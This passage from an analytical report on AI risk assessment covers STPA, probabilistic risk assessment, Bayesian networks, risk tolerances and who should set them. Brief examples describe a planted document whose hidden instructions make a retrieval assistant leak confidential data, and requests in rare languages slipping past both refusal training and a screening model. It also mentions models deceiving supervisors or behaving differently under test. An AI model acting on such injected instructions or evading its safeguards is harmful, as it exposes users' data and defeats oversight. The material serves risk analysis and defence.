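They argue against the strong claim that safety engineering defines the field, and they acknowledge that some writers only want to apply its lessons. Khlaaf's position is close to this weaker one, since she proposes a way to assess risks and does not try to define which research belongs in the field. The objection about governance also leaves out much of system safety. Dobbe quotes Leveson's list of what the discipline covers, which includes political processes, certification and the effect of the law on accident investigations.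 An STPA diagram can include a regulator as a controller and a licence as one of its control actions.

The objection about theory is harder to answer. STPA begins with losses and hazards that someone must already have thought of, and Mylius acknowledges that his analysis assumes an existing threat model. The idea that an AI agent might deliberately deceive its supervisors came from theoretical work, not from studying a control diagram. Analysts could then use STPA to find where a company's safeguards against such an agent are weak. If AI safety excluded the theory, engineers would lose some of the starting points for their analysis.

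### Capability, propensity or setting

If a language model can write attack code, the hazard might be its capability (what it can do), its propensity (what it tends to do), or its setting (its tools, its users and the people who oversee it). Guide 51's definition of a hazard, a potential source of harm, is broad enough to fit all three. Which one people choose determines what they measure and who has to act.

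| Hazard | In this example | What to measure | Typical controls | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model can find and exploit software flaws | The most it can do when testers push it | Leave material out of training; restrict release | Developer |
| Propensity | The model tends to help attackers, or attacks without instruction | How it behaves across many situations | Further training; monitoring | Mainly the developer |
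| Setting | The model has internet access and nobody reviews its actions | Its tools, permissions, users and supervision | Fewer permissions; human approval; logs | Mainly the company that deploys it |

Treating the capability as the hazard lets a developer test for it before anyone has decided how to use the model. This approach comes closest to the old idea of a hazard as an inherent property. As with chlorine, though, the hazardous property is also useful, since the skill that helps a thief find flaws also helps an engineer find and repair them. The approach also makes every deployment look equally hazardous, whether the model is in a sealed test environment or has a power company's passwords.

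Analysts who focus on propensity can distinguish a model that refuses harmful requests from one that offers harmful help unprompted, but a model may behave differently in tests than in use. Analysts who focus on the setting can use controls that people already know how to apply, such as permissions and approvals. However, someone must repeat the analysis whenever a customer connects a new tool.

Under Leveson's definition, the hazard is the state that these factors produce together. The calendar agent leaked an appointment because it could write emails, tended to explain itself and had access to private appointment titles. Removing any one of these would have prevented the leak. Before release, a developer can reasonably use capability as a stand-in for the hazard, because the other factors are partly unknown. A company that deploys the model knows its own tools and staff, and it needs the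 fuller, system-level analysis.

Ziosi and colleagues find that many developers' safety policies focus on capabilities and propensities and give less systematic attention to deployment and to what each set-up allows a model to do. They also find no standard way of recording who is responsible for what when one company's model runs inside another's product. Both companies can therefore fail to list a hazard that arises only when the model and the product are combined.

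## Probabilistic risk assessment, from nuclear reactors to AI

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates how likely an accident is, while HAZOP and STPA help analysts find what could go wrong without estimating its likelihood. In PRA, analysts break an accident down into smaller events, estimate a probability for each, and combine these into a probability for the accident. This is useful when an accident has happened too rarely to estimate its probability directly. For example, few reactors have melted down, but pumps fail often enough for engineers to know the rate.

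### The Reactor Safety Study

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study in 1975. Its team, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, used event trees to set out how an accident might unfold and fault trees to estimate how likely each safety system was to fail. Jackson, Raman and colleagues note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) that the study was the first large-scale use of both methods.

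The study estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Its summary compared the danger to the public from 100 reactors with the danger from falling meteors.

In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis told the Commission that the group could not determine whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but that their margins of error were far too narrow. Its reasons included sparse data, poor statistical methods and the difficulty of quantifying failures with a shared cause. The group still thought the trees were sound and recommended using them more widely. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and stopped treating the overall risk estimate as reliable.

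Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor lost coolant, the operators misread the situation, and part of the core melted. The study had found that small leaks and human error were greater dangers than a large pipe burst, which regulators had concentrated on, and this ranking proved more useful than its estimate of the total risk.

### Event trees and fault trees

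Suppose a reactor needs cooling whenever it loses outside electricity. An emergency diesel generator can power the cooling system, and if that fails, a steam-driven pump can do the job without electricity. (All the figures are invented.) An analyst builds an event tree forwards from the triggering event:

1. Estimate how often the triggering event occurs. The plant loses outside power 0.1 times a year, or once a decade.
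2. List the barriers in the order in which the plant relies on them: the generator, then the pump.
3. Split the tree at each barrier into success and failure. The generator fails with probability 0.01 and the pump with probability 0.05.
4. Multiply along each path. Both barriers fail 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00005 times a year, or once in 20,000 years.

The 0.01 for the generator comes from a fault tree, which the analyst builds backwards from the failure:

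1. Put the unwanted "top event" at the top: the generator does not run.
2. Write its immediate causes underneath. Join them with an OR gate if any one is enough and with an AND gate if all must occur together.
3. Break down each cause in the same way until reaching events with known or estimable probabilities.
4. Work back up. For independent causes, multiply the probabilities at an AND gate. At an OR gate, use P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B), which avoids counting the overlap twice.

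The probability that floodwater stops this generator during a power cut is 0.007. The generator also fails if its battery starter (0.03) and its compressed-air starter (0.1) both fail, which has a probability of 0.003. Combining 0.007 and 0.003 at the OR gate gives almost exactly 0.01. The tree also shows the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of events that cause the failure. Here they are flooding alone and the failure of both starters. Because flooding is the more likely of the two, flood protection would help more than a third starter.

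### When barriers fail together

The pump stands in the same basement as the generator, so the flood appears in both fault trees. Multiplying 0.01 by 0.05 assumes that the two failures are independent, but one flood could cause both. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single cause disables several parts. The pump might, for example, fail half the time when the generator has already failed.

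| Path after losing outside power | Times per year if failures are independent | Times per year if the pump fails in half of generator failures |
|---|---|---|
| Generator works | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| Generator fails, pump works | 0.00095 | 0.0005 |
| Both fail | 0.00005 | 0.0005 |

The dangerous outcome is now ten times as frequent, although neither barrier has become less reliable overall.

Safeguards on AI systems can share weaknesses in the same way. A developer might train a language model to refuse attack requests and use a second model to screen its replies. If 1 in 100 requests gets past the refusal training and 1 in 20 gets past the screen, then 1 in 2,000 would get past both if the failures were independent. But if the two models learned from similar examples, a request in a rare language might fool both. If the screen misses half of the requests that the main model fails to refuse,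 1 in 200 gets through. Developers can check for this by testing the screen only on requests that got past the refusal training. The failure rate may still rise after testing, because attackers look for shared weaknesses and reuse the ones they find.

### What the method needs

For a probabilistic risk assessment, analysts need a list of the ways a system can fail, a failure rate or defensible estimate for each, and some knowledge of how the failures depend on one another. They come much closer to having this information for a reactor than for a language model. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) compares AI with a power grid. Engineers can draw the grid's generators, lines and transformers and combine their failure rates, but a neural network does not divide into parts with known functions.

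Failure rates also suit random hardware faults better than design faults in software, an argument Khlaaf made against FMEA. Engineers can run a thousand similar pumps and calculate the average time between bearing failures. They call design faults systematic because they remain until someone changes the design. Khlaaf's example in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* is a race condition, in which two parts of a program wrongly use the same variable at the same time. Keeping a spare copy of the program, as one would keep a spare pump in case a bearing wears out, doesn't protect against this fault because the copy has it too.

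A systematic fault can still have a probability, which is the probability of meeting the conditions that trigger it. For a language model, the trigger may be a particular wording. How often that wording comes up depends on who is using the model and whether they are looking for it, so a failure rate measured on ordinary customers is a poor guide to the failure rate when criminals use the model. Retraining the model may remove some triggers and create others.

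Khlaaf rejects both fault trees and FMEA for AI. Her argument is strong against assigning failure rates to a model's internals, but weaker against using a fault tree for events around the model, such as a criminal getting access, a filter missing a request, or a company failing to notice an intruder. The main adaptations of PRA to AI focus on these outside events.

### Estimates in bands

Wisakanto and colleagues, at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, adapted PRA into a spreadsheet workbook. Assessors begin with aspect-oriented hazard analysis, which divides the search for hazards into four categories: what the AI system can do, what specialist knowledge it has, what its tools and surroundings let it do, and which parts of society it could damage. Each category branches into more specific aspects and example hazards, and assessors add their own.

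Assessors take one aspect at a time, imagine it at the highest level plausible for that system while holding the others fixed, and consider what new harm becomes possible. They look for harm from competence, such as a system devising an effective scam, and from incompetence, such as a system giving confident but wrong advice to people running a power station. In the more thorough versions of the assessment, they also examine pairs of aspects. For example, knowledge of software flaws becomes more dangerous in a system with privileged access to a network.

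The assessors then trace a path from the aspect to the harm. In one example, an AI assistant adds outside documents to its knowledge base. An attacker plants a document containing hidden instructions, the assistant retrieves it while answering a routine question, and the instructions lead it to forward confidential data. Assessors can work forwards from the aspect, as in an event tree, or backwards from the harm, as in a fault tree. They also consider how a harm could spread through society, for instance when many hospitals adopt models with the same bias.

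Finally, they choose a severity band and a likelihood band. The six severity bands start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths, with equivalents for harms such as economic and environmental damage. Most of the nine likelihood bands cover a tenfold range. A lookup table converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. For example, an event that kills at least 700 people and has a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 is at level 5. If team members still disagree after comparing their reasoning, the team keeps the highest well-justified estimate. The summary reports the highest risk level for each group of aspects.

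Wisakanto and colleagues chose bands because exact probabilities for unprecedented events would imply knowledge that nobody has. The bands are wide enough to limit the effect of some errors. In the reactor example, the tenfold error from ignoring the flood would move the estimate by one band. But uncertainty grows when assessors multiply the probabilities of several steps. If each of three probabilities could lie anywhere in a tenfold range, the product could lie anywhere in a thousandfold range. The lookup table can also hide progress. For an event that kills at least 20 people, cutting the probability from 1 in 5 to 1 in 50 leaves the risk at level 5.

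Experts who reviewed the framework liked how it breaks down scenarios and records uncertainty, but asked for exercises to calibrate assessors. The workbook was still an early version in initial user testing. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that different assessments may produce different risk levels, and that they favoured broad coverage over depth on any one threat.

### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

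The non-profit SaferAI took the opposite approach, modelling a few scenarios in detail. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps: choose scenarios, break them into measurable factors, estimate the risk without AI, choose indicators of AI ability, estimate how AI changes each factor, and combine the results. For cyberattacks, the calculation is

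expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success.

Because the factors multiply, small changes add up. If AI raises each of the four by 20%, expected damage roughly doubles.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, and assumed that an attacker must complete every step. The probability of success is then

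P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁),

where each term is the chance of completing a step given that the attacker has completed the earlier ones. This avoids the mistake in the reactor example, provided the estimates really are conditional. To keep the questions simple, the team asked experts to condition only on the previous step. That gives the same answer only if the earlier steps provide no further information about the attacker's chances, or if the experts take them as already completed.

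The indicators were scores on two tests of hacking ability, Cybench (40 puzzles from hacking competitions) and BountyBench (40 real software flaws). Experts estimated, for example, how likely a criminal group would be to complete a step if its AI could solve every task up to a given difficulty. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. After discussing their reasons, they estimated again. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from the experts' ranges to produce a distribution of possible damage. Each draw took all its values from one expert, which preserved any consistent optimism or pessimism in that expert's estimates.

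Collecting estimates from experts is slow. One scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, required 50 estimates from each expert in each round. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part, all for that scenario. For the other scenarios, the team used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts with different backgrounds, and a human expert checked its estimates for implausible values.

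AI at the level of October 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. An AI that could solve every task in both tests raised it considerably further. No single factor drove the increase across scenarios, and neither novices nor experts consistently benefited more from AI.

Several details weaken these results. In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but some of their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. In some cases, the increase in total risk based on the human estimates was more than ten times as large as the increase based on the simulated ones. Phishing showed the biggest increase at 2025 levels of AI, yet neither test measures the ability to deceive people. In the two scenarios where AI appeared to reduce the damage, the reduction was partly an artifact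 of the estimation method. The simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average.

An earlier exercise also showed how much estimates depend on which experts take part. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) reports that two groups of experts diverged because each settled on a different rationale during its discussion. Overall, the experts estimated that the models of the time might raise attackers' likelihood of success by 5–10%.

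### Bayesian networks

SaferAI stores each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect variables and each variable's probabilities depend on those with arrows leading into it. A network can represent a shared cause directly. For the reactor, arrows would run from the flood to both the generator and the pump. Suppose 1% of power cuts come with a flood, and a flood stops each machine with probability 0.7. Without a flood, the generator fails with probability 0.003 and the pump with probability 0.043. The chance that both fail is

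0.01 × 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.99 × 0.003 × 0.043 ≈ 0.005.

The generator fails in about 1% of power cuts, and the pump fails in about half of those cases, as assumed earlier. Moving the pump upstairs would remove the arrow from the flood to the pump. Both machines would then fail together about 0.00004 times a year instead of 0.0005.

Jackson and colleagues compare SaferAI's approach with an earlier proposal from some of their group, which uses a Bayesian network to judge whether an AI-enabled cyber threat has crossed a set limit. The network includes defences as well as attacks, and developers or regulators can update its estimates as evidence arrives. However, standard Bayesian networks cannot contain loops, which makes it hard to represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other. They also grow quickly, since a variable that depends on ten yes-or-no variables needs probabilities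 for each of their 1,024 combinations.

### What 22 experts left open

In 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported on a workshop where 22 experts discussed what it would take to make such models dependable. The paper's authors include people who built the methods described above, so it is an insiders' list of problems, but a frank one. Among the open questions are:

- **Dependence.** Most current models assume that their factors are independent, with little justification. An AI that writes good malware is probably also good at hiding it. Ten factors have 45 pairs that might be related, and estimating those relationships can add more uncertainty than it removes.
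- **Structure.** Nobody has established which kind of tree or network suits which AI risk, and results from different structures are hard to compare.
- **Change.** Most models describe one attack against fixed defences, although both sides adapt within hours during an attack and from month to month afterwards.
- **Coverage.** Nobody knows how many scenarios are enough. Models that leave some out may give only a lower bound on the total risk.
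- **Evidence.** Test scores show that an ability exists, not how often people will use it to cause harm. Data on attacks without AI will become harder to find as attackers adopt it, which removes the baseline.
- **Experts.** Few people understand both AI and the relevant threat. Skilled general forecasters might help. Simulated experts are cheaper, but using AI to estimate the risk from AI is circular.
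- **Validation.** Insurers can compare flood models with past floods. The catastrophes in AI models have not happened, and the models exist partly to prevent them.
- **Responsibility.** Some participants wanted developers to build the basic models and outsiders to challenge them. The group had not settled who should maintain the models, who should see the sensitive details, or how to protect companies that disclose a risk before they have fixed it.

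Participants agreed more on using several models, as climate scientists do, instead of searching for a single best one. If models built on different assumptions rank the same safeguard first, that ranking deserves more trust, even if their estimates of total damage differ. Participants also broadly agreed that new evidence, such as a much more capable AI or a new kind of attack, should trigger an update, and that updating on a fixed schedule was not enough.

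Researchers can study some of these questions with experiments. For example, they can give novice hackers a task with and without AI, and compare the difference in results with the risk model's estimate for that step. This would test one part of the model without waiting for a catastrophe.

### Rough numbers or none

The argument for using rough numbers is that other people can challenge them. A forecast that AI will increase the damage from cybercrime tenfold is easier to prove wrong than a forecast that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime. To test whether a reviewer would notice bad figures, Murray and colleagues sent a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. One reviewer is a very small sample, but it would have been hard for him to object so specifically if the estimates had only said "likely".

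Some workshop participants doubted that the evidence supports detailed models. They warned that extra detail can give a "false sense of accuracy" when the result depends heavily on poorly grounded assumptions. A decision-maker may remember the dollar figure and forget the range around it. Publishing the range helps but does not fully solve the problem, because the range itself may be wrong. The review group found the ranges in the Reactor Safety Study far too narrow.

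Rough numbers still seem worth producing for comparing safeguards, finding the step where better evidence would help most, and locating disagreements. They can still be useful for these purposes when the total is wrong, just as the Reactor Safety Study's ranking of accidents held up despite errors in its total. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions. Deciding whether to release an AI model requires better numbers than a ranking does. If a risk model covers only some scenarios but estimates those soundly, a high total can be enough reason to hold the AI back, but a low total cannot show that it is safe to release.

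## Risk tolerance and who sets it

Older industries often set a written limit in advance on how much risk is acceptable, called a risk tolerance. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls it a risk threshold. The paper reviews industries including aviation, nuclear power and shipping, and finds that regulators choose the level in three main ways: they look at the risks people already live with, copy another industry's figure, or weigh costs against benefits. Copying appears to be the most common.

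### Starr's comparison with everyday risks

In 1969 the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of probabilistic risk analysis, proposed answering the question "How safe is safe enough?" by examining the risks that people already ran in return for the benefits of technology. *Risk Acceptance Criteria or "How Safe is Safe Enough?"* (Cornwell and Meyer, 1997) reports his finding that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose as from those that others impose on them. Skiers, for example, choose to take a risk, whereas people living near a power station usually have little say in where it is built. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's users might accept more risk from it than would hospital patients who could lose power if a criminal used it to attack the grid.

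Starr described how society had balanced risks and benefits in the past, which is an unreliable guide to what it should accept. People may run a risk because they do not know about it or cannot afford to avoid it. *Revealed Preferences* (1975), Otway and Cohen's commentary on Starr's method, notes that researchers can also ask people what they prefer instead of inferring it from statistics.

Starr (1981), in *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, later proposed an upper bound and a lower design target for the risk of death from reactors. The upper bound was about 1 in 10,000 per person per year, which he considered similar to the routine risks that people normally accept. The article's abstract gives the design target as 10⁻⁸ per year and also as 0.1 deaths per million people per year, but 10⁻⁸ is 0.01 deaths per million. Solomon and Nelson (1982), in *An Evaluation of Alternative Safety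 Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, list his target as 10⁻⁸, or 1 in 100 million, which is probably what he meant. Later works have repeated both figures.

The gap between the target and the upper bound was deliberate. A designer who aims for 1 in 100 million can underestimate the risk by a factor of 10,000 and still stay within the bound. Solomon and Nelson thought such a wide gap might cancel the benefit of having a number.

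### Tolerable risk in the UK

The UK uses two limits to divide risk into three regions. Koessler and colleagues, citing the Office for Nuclear Regulation, give figures for both limits on the risk of death that a nuclear plant imposes on a member of the public. The figures are per plant-year, meaning one year of one plant's operation.

| Region | Chance of death | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
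| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop |
| Tolerable | Between the two limits | Reduce the risk as low as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Usually nothing further |

The duty in the middle region, known as ALARP, goes back to the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. An operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of the next improvement would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit.

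Suppose 1,000 people live near a waterworks' chlorine tank. Each has a 1 in 50,000 yearly chance of dying in a leak, and a second shut-off valve would cut this to 1 in 200,000. Over 20 years, the valve would prevent 0.3 deaths. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the benefit is £600,000. The waterworks would have to buy the valve if it cost £500,000, and probably also if it cost £900,000, because that is more than the benefit but not grossly more. It would not have to buy the valve if it cost £20 million.

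ALARP partly addresses Kaplan and Garrick's objection that even a small risk is unacceptable if a cheap fix would remove it. Critics call the duty vague and say it can make organisations too cautious and stifle innovation. It could still be useful for AI, because a developer may be able to judge the cost and effect of one more safeguard even when it cannot estimate the total risk well. But ALARP alone cannot show that the risk is below the upper limit.

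A limit on one person's risk also does not restrict how many people may bear it. If 10,000 neighbours each had a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of death, one of them would die each year on average. Many regulators therefore set separate limits for accidents that kill several people at once, and these limits vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million (Britain, for transporting dangerous substances) to 1 in 100 billion (Switzerland, for fixed installations and tunnels). Limits on individual risk vary much less, possibly because regulators copied them from one another.

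### How the US chose its nuclear safety goals

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's advisory committee on reactor safety recommended numerical safety goals. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), the committee published a trial version in 1980. The committee distinguished the technical work of estimating risk from the "predominantly social and political" task of choosing the limits.

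In 1981 the Commission held two workshops with people from industry, public-interest groups and universities. It published a proposal for comment in 1982, adopted a revised version for a two-year trial in 1983, and issued its final policy in 1986.

Under the 1983 version, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden accidental death for the average person living within one mile of the site boundary. A plant's operation should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of dying from cancer for the surrounding population, generally counted as everyone within 50 miles. The Commission's 1982 proposal also said that a large-scale core melt should normally be less likely than 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. It added this limit because estimates of what would happen after a melt were especially uncertain.

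There was little agreement on the right numbers. Solomon and Nelson, at the research organisation RAND, reviewed about 90 proposed criteria from the US and elsewhere. The limits on core melts ranged from 1 in 2 million to about 1 in 220 per reactor-year. Proposals with equally plausible reasons often differed by factors of ten or more, and some identical numbers were proposed for quite different reasons. It is therefore hard to judge from the number alone whether the reasoning behind it is sound.

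### Per hour, per year or per query

The US aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours is extremely strict for a single aircraft, which would have to fly continuously for about 114,000 years to reach a billion hours. But the expected number of failures rises with use, so the same limit per unit of use allows more failures for a widely used technology than for a rarely used one.

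| Activity | Chance of the event | Amount of use per year | Expected events per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One aircraft in continuous flight | 1 in a billion per hour | 8,760 hours | 0.000009 |
| A fleet of aircraft | 1 in a billion per hour | 50 million hours | 0.05 |
| A language model | 1 in a billion per query | 365 billion queries | 365 |

The figures for the fleet and the model's use are invented. At a billion queries a day, a one-in-a-billion chance per query means one expected event a day. Reducing that to one expected event per century would require a chance of about 1 in 36.5 trillion per query. For catastrophic harm, a yearly limit covering all use of the model is therefore better than a limit per query. It also discourages developers from ignoring the effect of growing use on safety.

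How strict a limit is also depends on the period and the dangers it covers. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month period might suit AI companies' business cycle, but a biological weapon could take several years to develop, which would put it outside that period. US regulators of rocket launches once set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which left the total about the same. If an AI developer sets a separate 1% limit for each of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, it accepts a total risk of up to about 3%.

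### What AI developers use instead

Most AI developers' policies use capability thresholds instead of risk tolerances. For example, a developer might require stronger safeguards for any model that can give a novice working instructions for a biological weapon. By mid-2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published policies with such thresholds. At a summit in Seoul that year, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. The agreement let them define these thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, or other factors.

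Developers have good reason to base thresholds on capabilities, because they can test capabilities much more reliably than they can estimate future harm. But a capability is only one part of the risk. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly considered whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and paid little attention to how likely that harm was. They warn that such thresholds can be too strict. The thresholds could also be too loose if there are many attackers or defences are poor.

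Capability thresholds can also allow very different levels of risk without anyone noticing. A company might set thresholds for hacking and biology that both sound sensible, even though the hacking threshold permits 100 times as many expected deaths. Stating limits in deaths or dollars would reveal the difference. Terminology can add to the confusion. OpenAI's 2023 framework called its capability thresholds "risk thresholds", although they didn't include the likelihood of harm.

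A safety limit can reasonably use a stand-in for harm. Nuclear regulators, for example, limit the likelihood of a core melt, which is easier to assess than deaths, and analysts have methods for tracing what might follow a melt. A capability threshold is also a stand-in for harm, but it contains no likelihood, so someone must supply one before the threshold can support a claim about acceptable risk.

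### Marginal risk and moving baselines

Many discussions of AI use marginal risk, the risk a system adds compared with a chosen baseline. For example, cyberattacks happened before language models existed, so it would make little sense to attribute every future attack to a new model. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer marginal risk where AI worsens an existing risk. They would state the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

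Choosing the baseline is difficult. It could be the world without AI, the world with rivals' current models, or the world with all current models, including the developer's own. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious attack on a power grid is 2% without AI, each of four new models adds half a percentage point, and the developers' policies allow each release to add at most half a point.

| Situation | Yearly chance of an attack | Increase over models already available | Increase over no AI |
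|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.0% | – | – |
| After model A | 2.5% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| After model B | 3.0% | 0.5 points | 1.0 point |
| After model C | 3.5% | 0.5 points | 1.5 points |
| After model D | 4.0% | 0.5 points | 2.0 points |

If the baseline is the models already available, all four releases pass and the risk doubles, but if it is the world without AI, only model A passes. Koessler and colleagues describe a worse version of the first baseline, in which developers also include the models they expect competitors to release. Each company could then act recklessly because it expects the others to do so.

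French rail and tram projects follow a principle known as GAME (*globalement au moins équivalent*, or "overall at least equivalent"), which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as comparable existing ones. A new metro line can be less safe in one respect if improvements in another keep its total risk no higher than that of existing lines. If each new system becomes the reference for the next, the principle prevents safety from declining gradually over successive projects.

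Applied to AI, this rule would be much stricter than a limit on marginal risk, because a more capable model would need safeguards that fully offset the risk from its extra abilities. The rule also needs a comparable earlier system as a reference. A new metro line does much the same job as an old one, but a new AI model may do things that no earlier model could. Meeting the rule is also not enough if the earlier model was already too dangerous, since the new model could be just as dangerous.

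Some people propose the average human as the baseline for AI that takes over human work. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) reject this baseline for safety-critical uses because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. Their objection is strongest where staff and procedures are prepared only for human mistakes. The comparison is still useful, since a hospital choosing between a doctor and a program needs to know which harms fewer patients.

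A baseline fixed at a particular date would prevent the drift shown in the table, but it would become harder to use because data on attacks without AI will become scarce. A practical compromise would be to report the increase over both the fixed baseline and the models now available, and to apply the limit only to the increase over the fixed baseline.

### Using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds

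Koessler and colleagues propose using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. A company or regulator would first state how much risk is acceptable. Analysts would then trace how a model's capabilities could lead to harm and work out what level of capability, with which safeguards, would push the risk above that limit. That level would become the capability threshold, which the company would use for most of its decisions.

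In this invented example, a developer decides that its model may add at most 0.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of a serious attack on a power grid. It expects five criminal groups a year to try to use the model. The second column gives the chance that a group which gets past the safeguards succeeds because of the model's help.

| Model's score on a hacking test | Chance of success per group | Added yearly risk if 1 in 10 groups gets past the safeguards | Added yearly risk if 1 in 50 does |
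|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% | 0.1 points | 0.02 points |
| 60% | 1% | 0.5 points | 0.1 points |
| 90% | 5% | 2.5 points | 0.5 points |

With the weaker safeguards, the developer would set its capability threshold at a test score of 60%. It would need the stronger safeguards to release a model that scores 90%. Because the threshold now follows from stated reasoning, outsiders can dispute each step.

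The result depends on the accuracy of the estimates. If 50 groups tried instead of five, the weaker safeguards would be inadequate even for a model scoring 30%. So until estimates improve, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. Crossing a threshold might require the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests. A regulator might also be able to veto the release.

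They also expect companies to be tempted to produce low risk estimates. One remedy is to ask different assessors about different steps of an attack, so that no one assessor works out the total risk. Regulators could also make their own estimates, but this would take considerable expertise.

The proposal lets a company keep a capability threshold that it has found allows too much risk, because the model is very beneficial or the risk estimate seems unreliable. Both reasons may be good, but a limit that the company can set aside in this way is weaker than the aviation limit. Requiring the company to publish its reasons, or to get an outside body's permission, would make the limit harder to ignore.

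### Who should decide

Khlaaf and West, of the AI Now Institute, argue that setting a risk tolerance involves deciding how many deaths are acceptable, and that democratic bodies should make that decision. They say AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have taken it over, citing an arms race with China and speculative existential risks. They write mainly about military AI, but they expect weak military standards to spread to civilian systems.

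They call part of this process "safety revisionism", which means replacing established safety methods and terms with vaguer ones while keeping the authority of the old words. One of their examples is the aim that a model should not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", which doesn't define a catastrophe or set a limit on its likelihood. They want civil society, legislatures and judicial bodies to agree on tolerances through public deliberation.

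Starr thought that a technologist's role in a democracy ended with measuring the risks. He saw decision-making by experts as a sign of an autocratic society.

Their main point is sound, and it fits Guide 51, under which tolerable risk depends on society's values. AI companies also profit from releasing their models, while people outside the companies bear much of the harm. Koessler and colleagues likewise think regulators have the most legitimacy to set risk thresholds.

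The history of US nuclear safety limits only partly fits Khlaaf and West's description of them as largely the product of broad democratic deliberation. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required "adequate protection" of the public without defining it, and Congress left the details to an expert agency. For years, the agency judged reactors safe enough to operate without quantifying the remaining risk. The final safety goals came 32 years after the Act.

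Industry took part too. The Atomic Industrial Forum proposed its own limits, as did Starr, then at the Electric Power Research Institute. His actions suggest that technologists may propose a tolerance but public authorities decide whether to adopt it, which is a less strict rule than the one Khlaaf and West draw from him.

It is also hard to show that AI companies have weakened society's risk tolerances if the companies have not stated what risks they accept. The better-supported complaint is that outsiders cannot tell whether they have. Campos and colleagues, most of whom worked at SaferAI, made much the same complaint about developers' policies. They agree that regulators should set the tolerance, but they want developers to state one until regulators do. SaferAI also considers whether developers have stated a tolerance when it rates them.

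The argument for an interim figure is that a company accepts some level of risk whenever it releases a model, whether or not it writes the level down. A published figure lets outsiders object that it is too high, compare companies, and notice if the company later changes it. Choosing the figure before testing also makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. Khlaaf and West themselves say that agreeing on tolerances can take years or decades, and AI companies will release many models in that time.

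A temporary risk limit could become permanent. Regulators often copy existing limits, so a company's first guess could become the starting point for law. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, companies already define their own criteria for accepting risk.

Self-interest is also a weaker safeguard in AI than in nuclear power. Starr argued that a nuclear plant's owners might demand more safety than the public would, because an accident could destroy their investment. He still wanted regulators to require remote sites and containment buildings, which protect the public but not the plant. If a criminal uses an AI model to cause a blackout, the model is undamaged. The developer may face lawsuits and lose customers, but other people bear most of the loss.

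On balance, developers should state a risk tolerance now, provided they label it as provisional, explain how they chose it, and let outsiders examine the risk estimates they compare with it. This would give legislators a proposal to reject or tighten. It would not make a company's figure democratically legitimate, and regulators should not wait for developers to agree on one.

### When nobody can measure the risk

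If estimates of AI risk are unreliable, a limit of 1% a year may look like a safety standard but make no practical difference, whether a company or a regulator sets it.

The nuclear record gives this objection some support. Solomon and Nelson concluded that none of the roughly 90 criteria they examined dealt adequately with uncertain data. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission left sabotage and the theft of nuclear material out of its safety goals because it had no basis for measuring those risks, which it intended to keep very low by other means. Criminal misuse of AI resembles sabotage more than a pump failure, so setting a numerical tolerance for misuse goes further than the Commission did in its safety goals.

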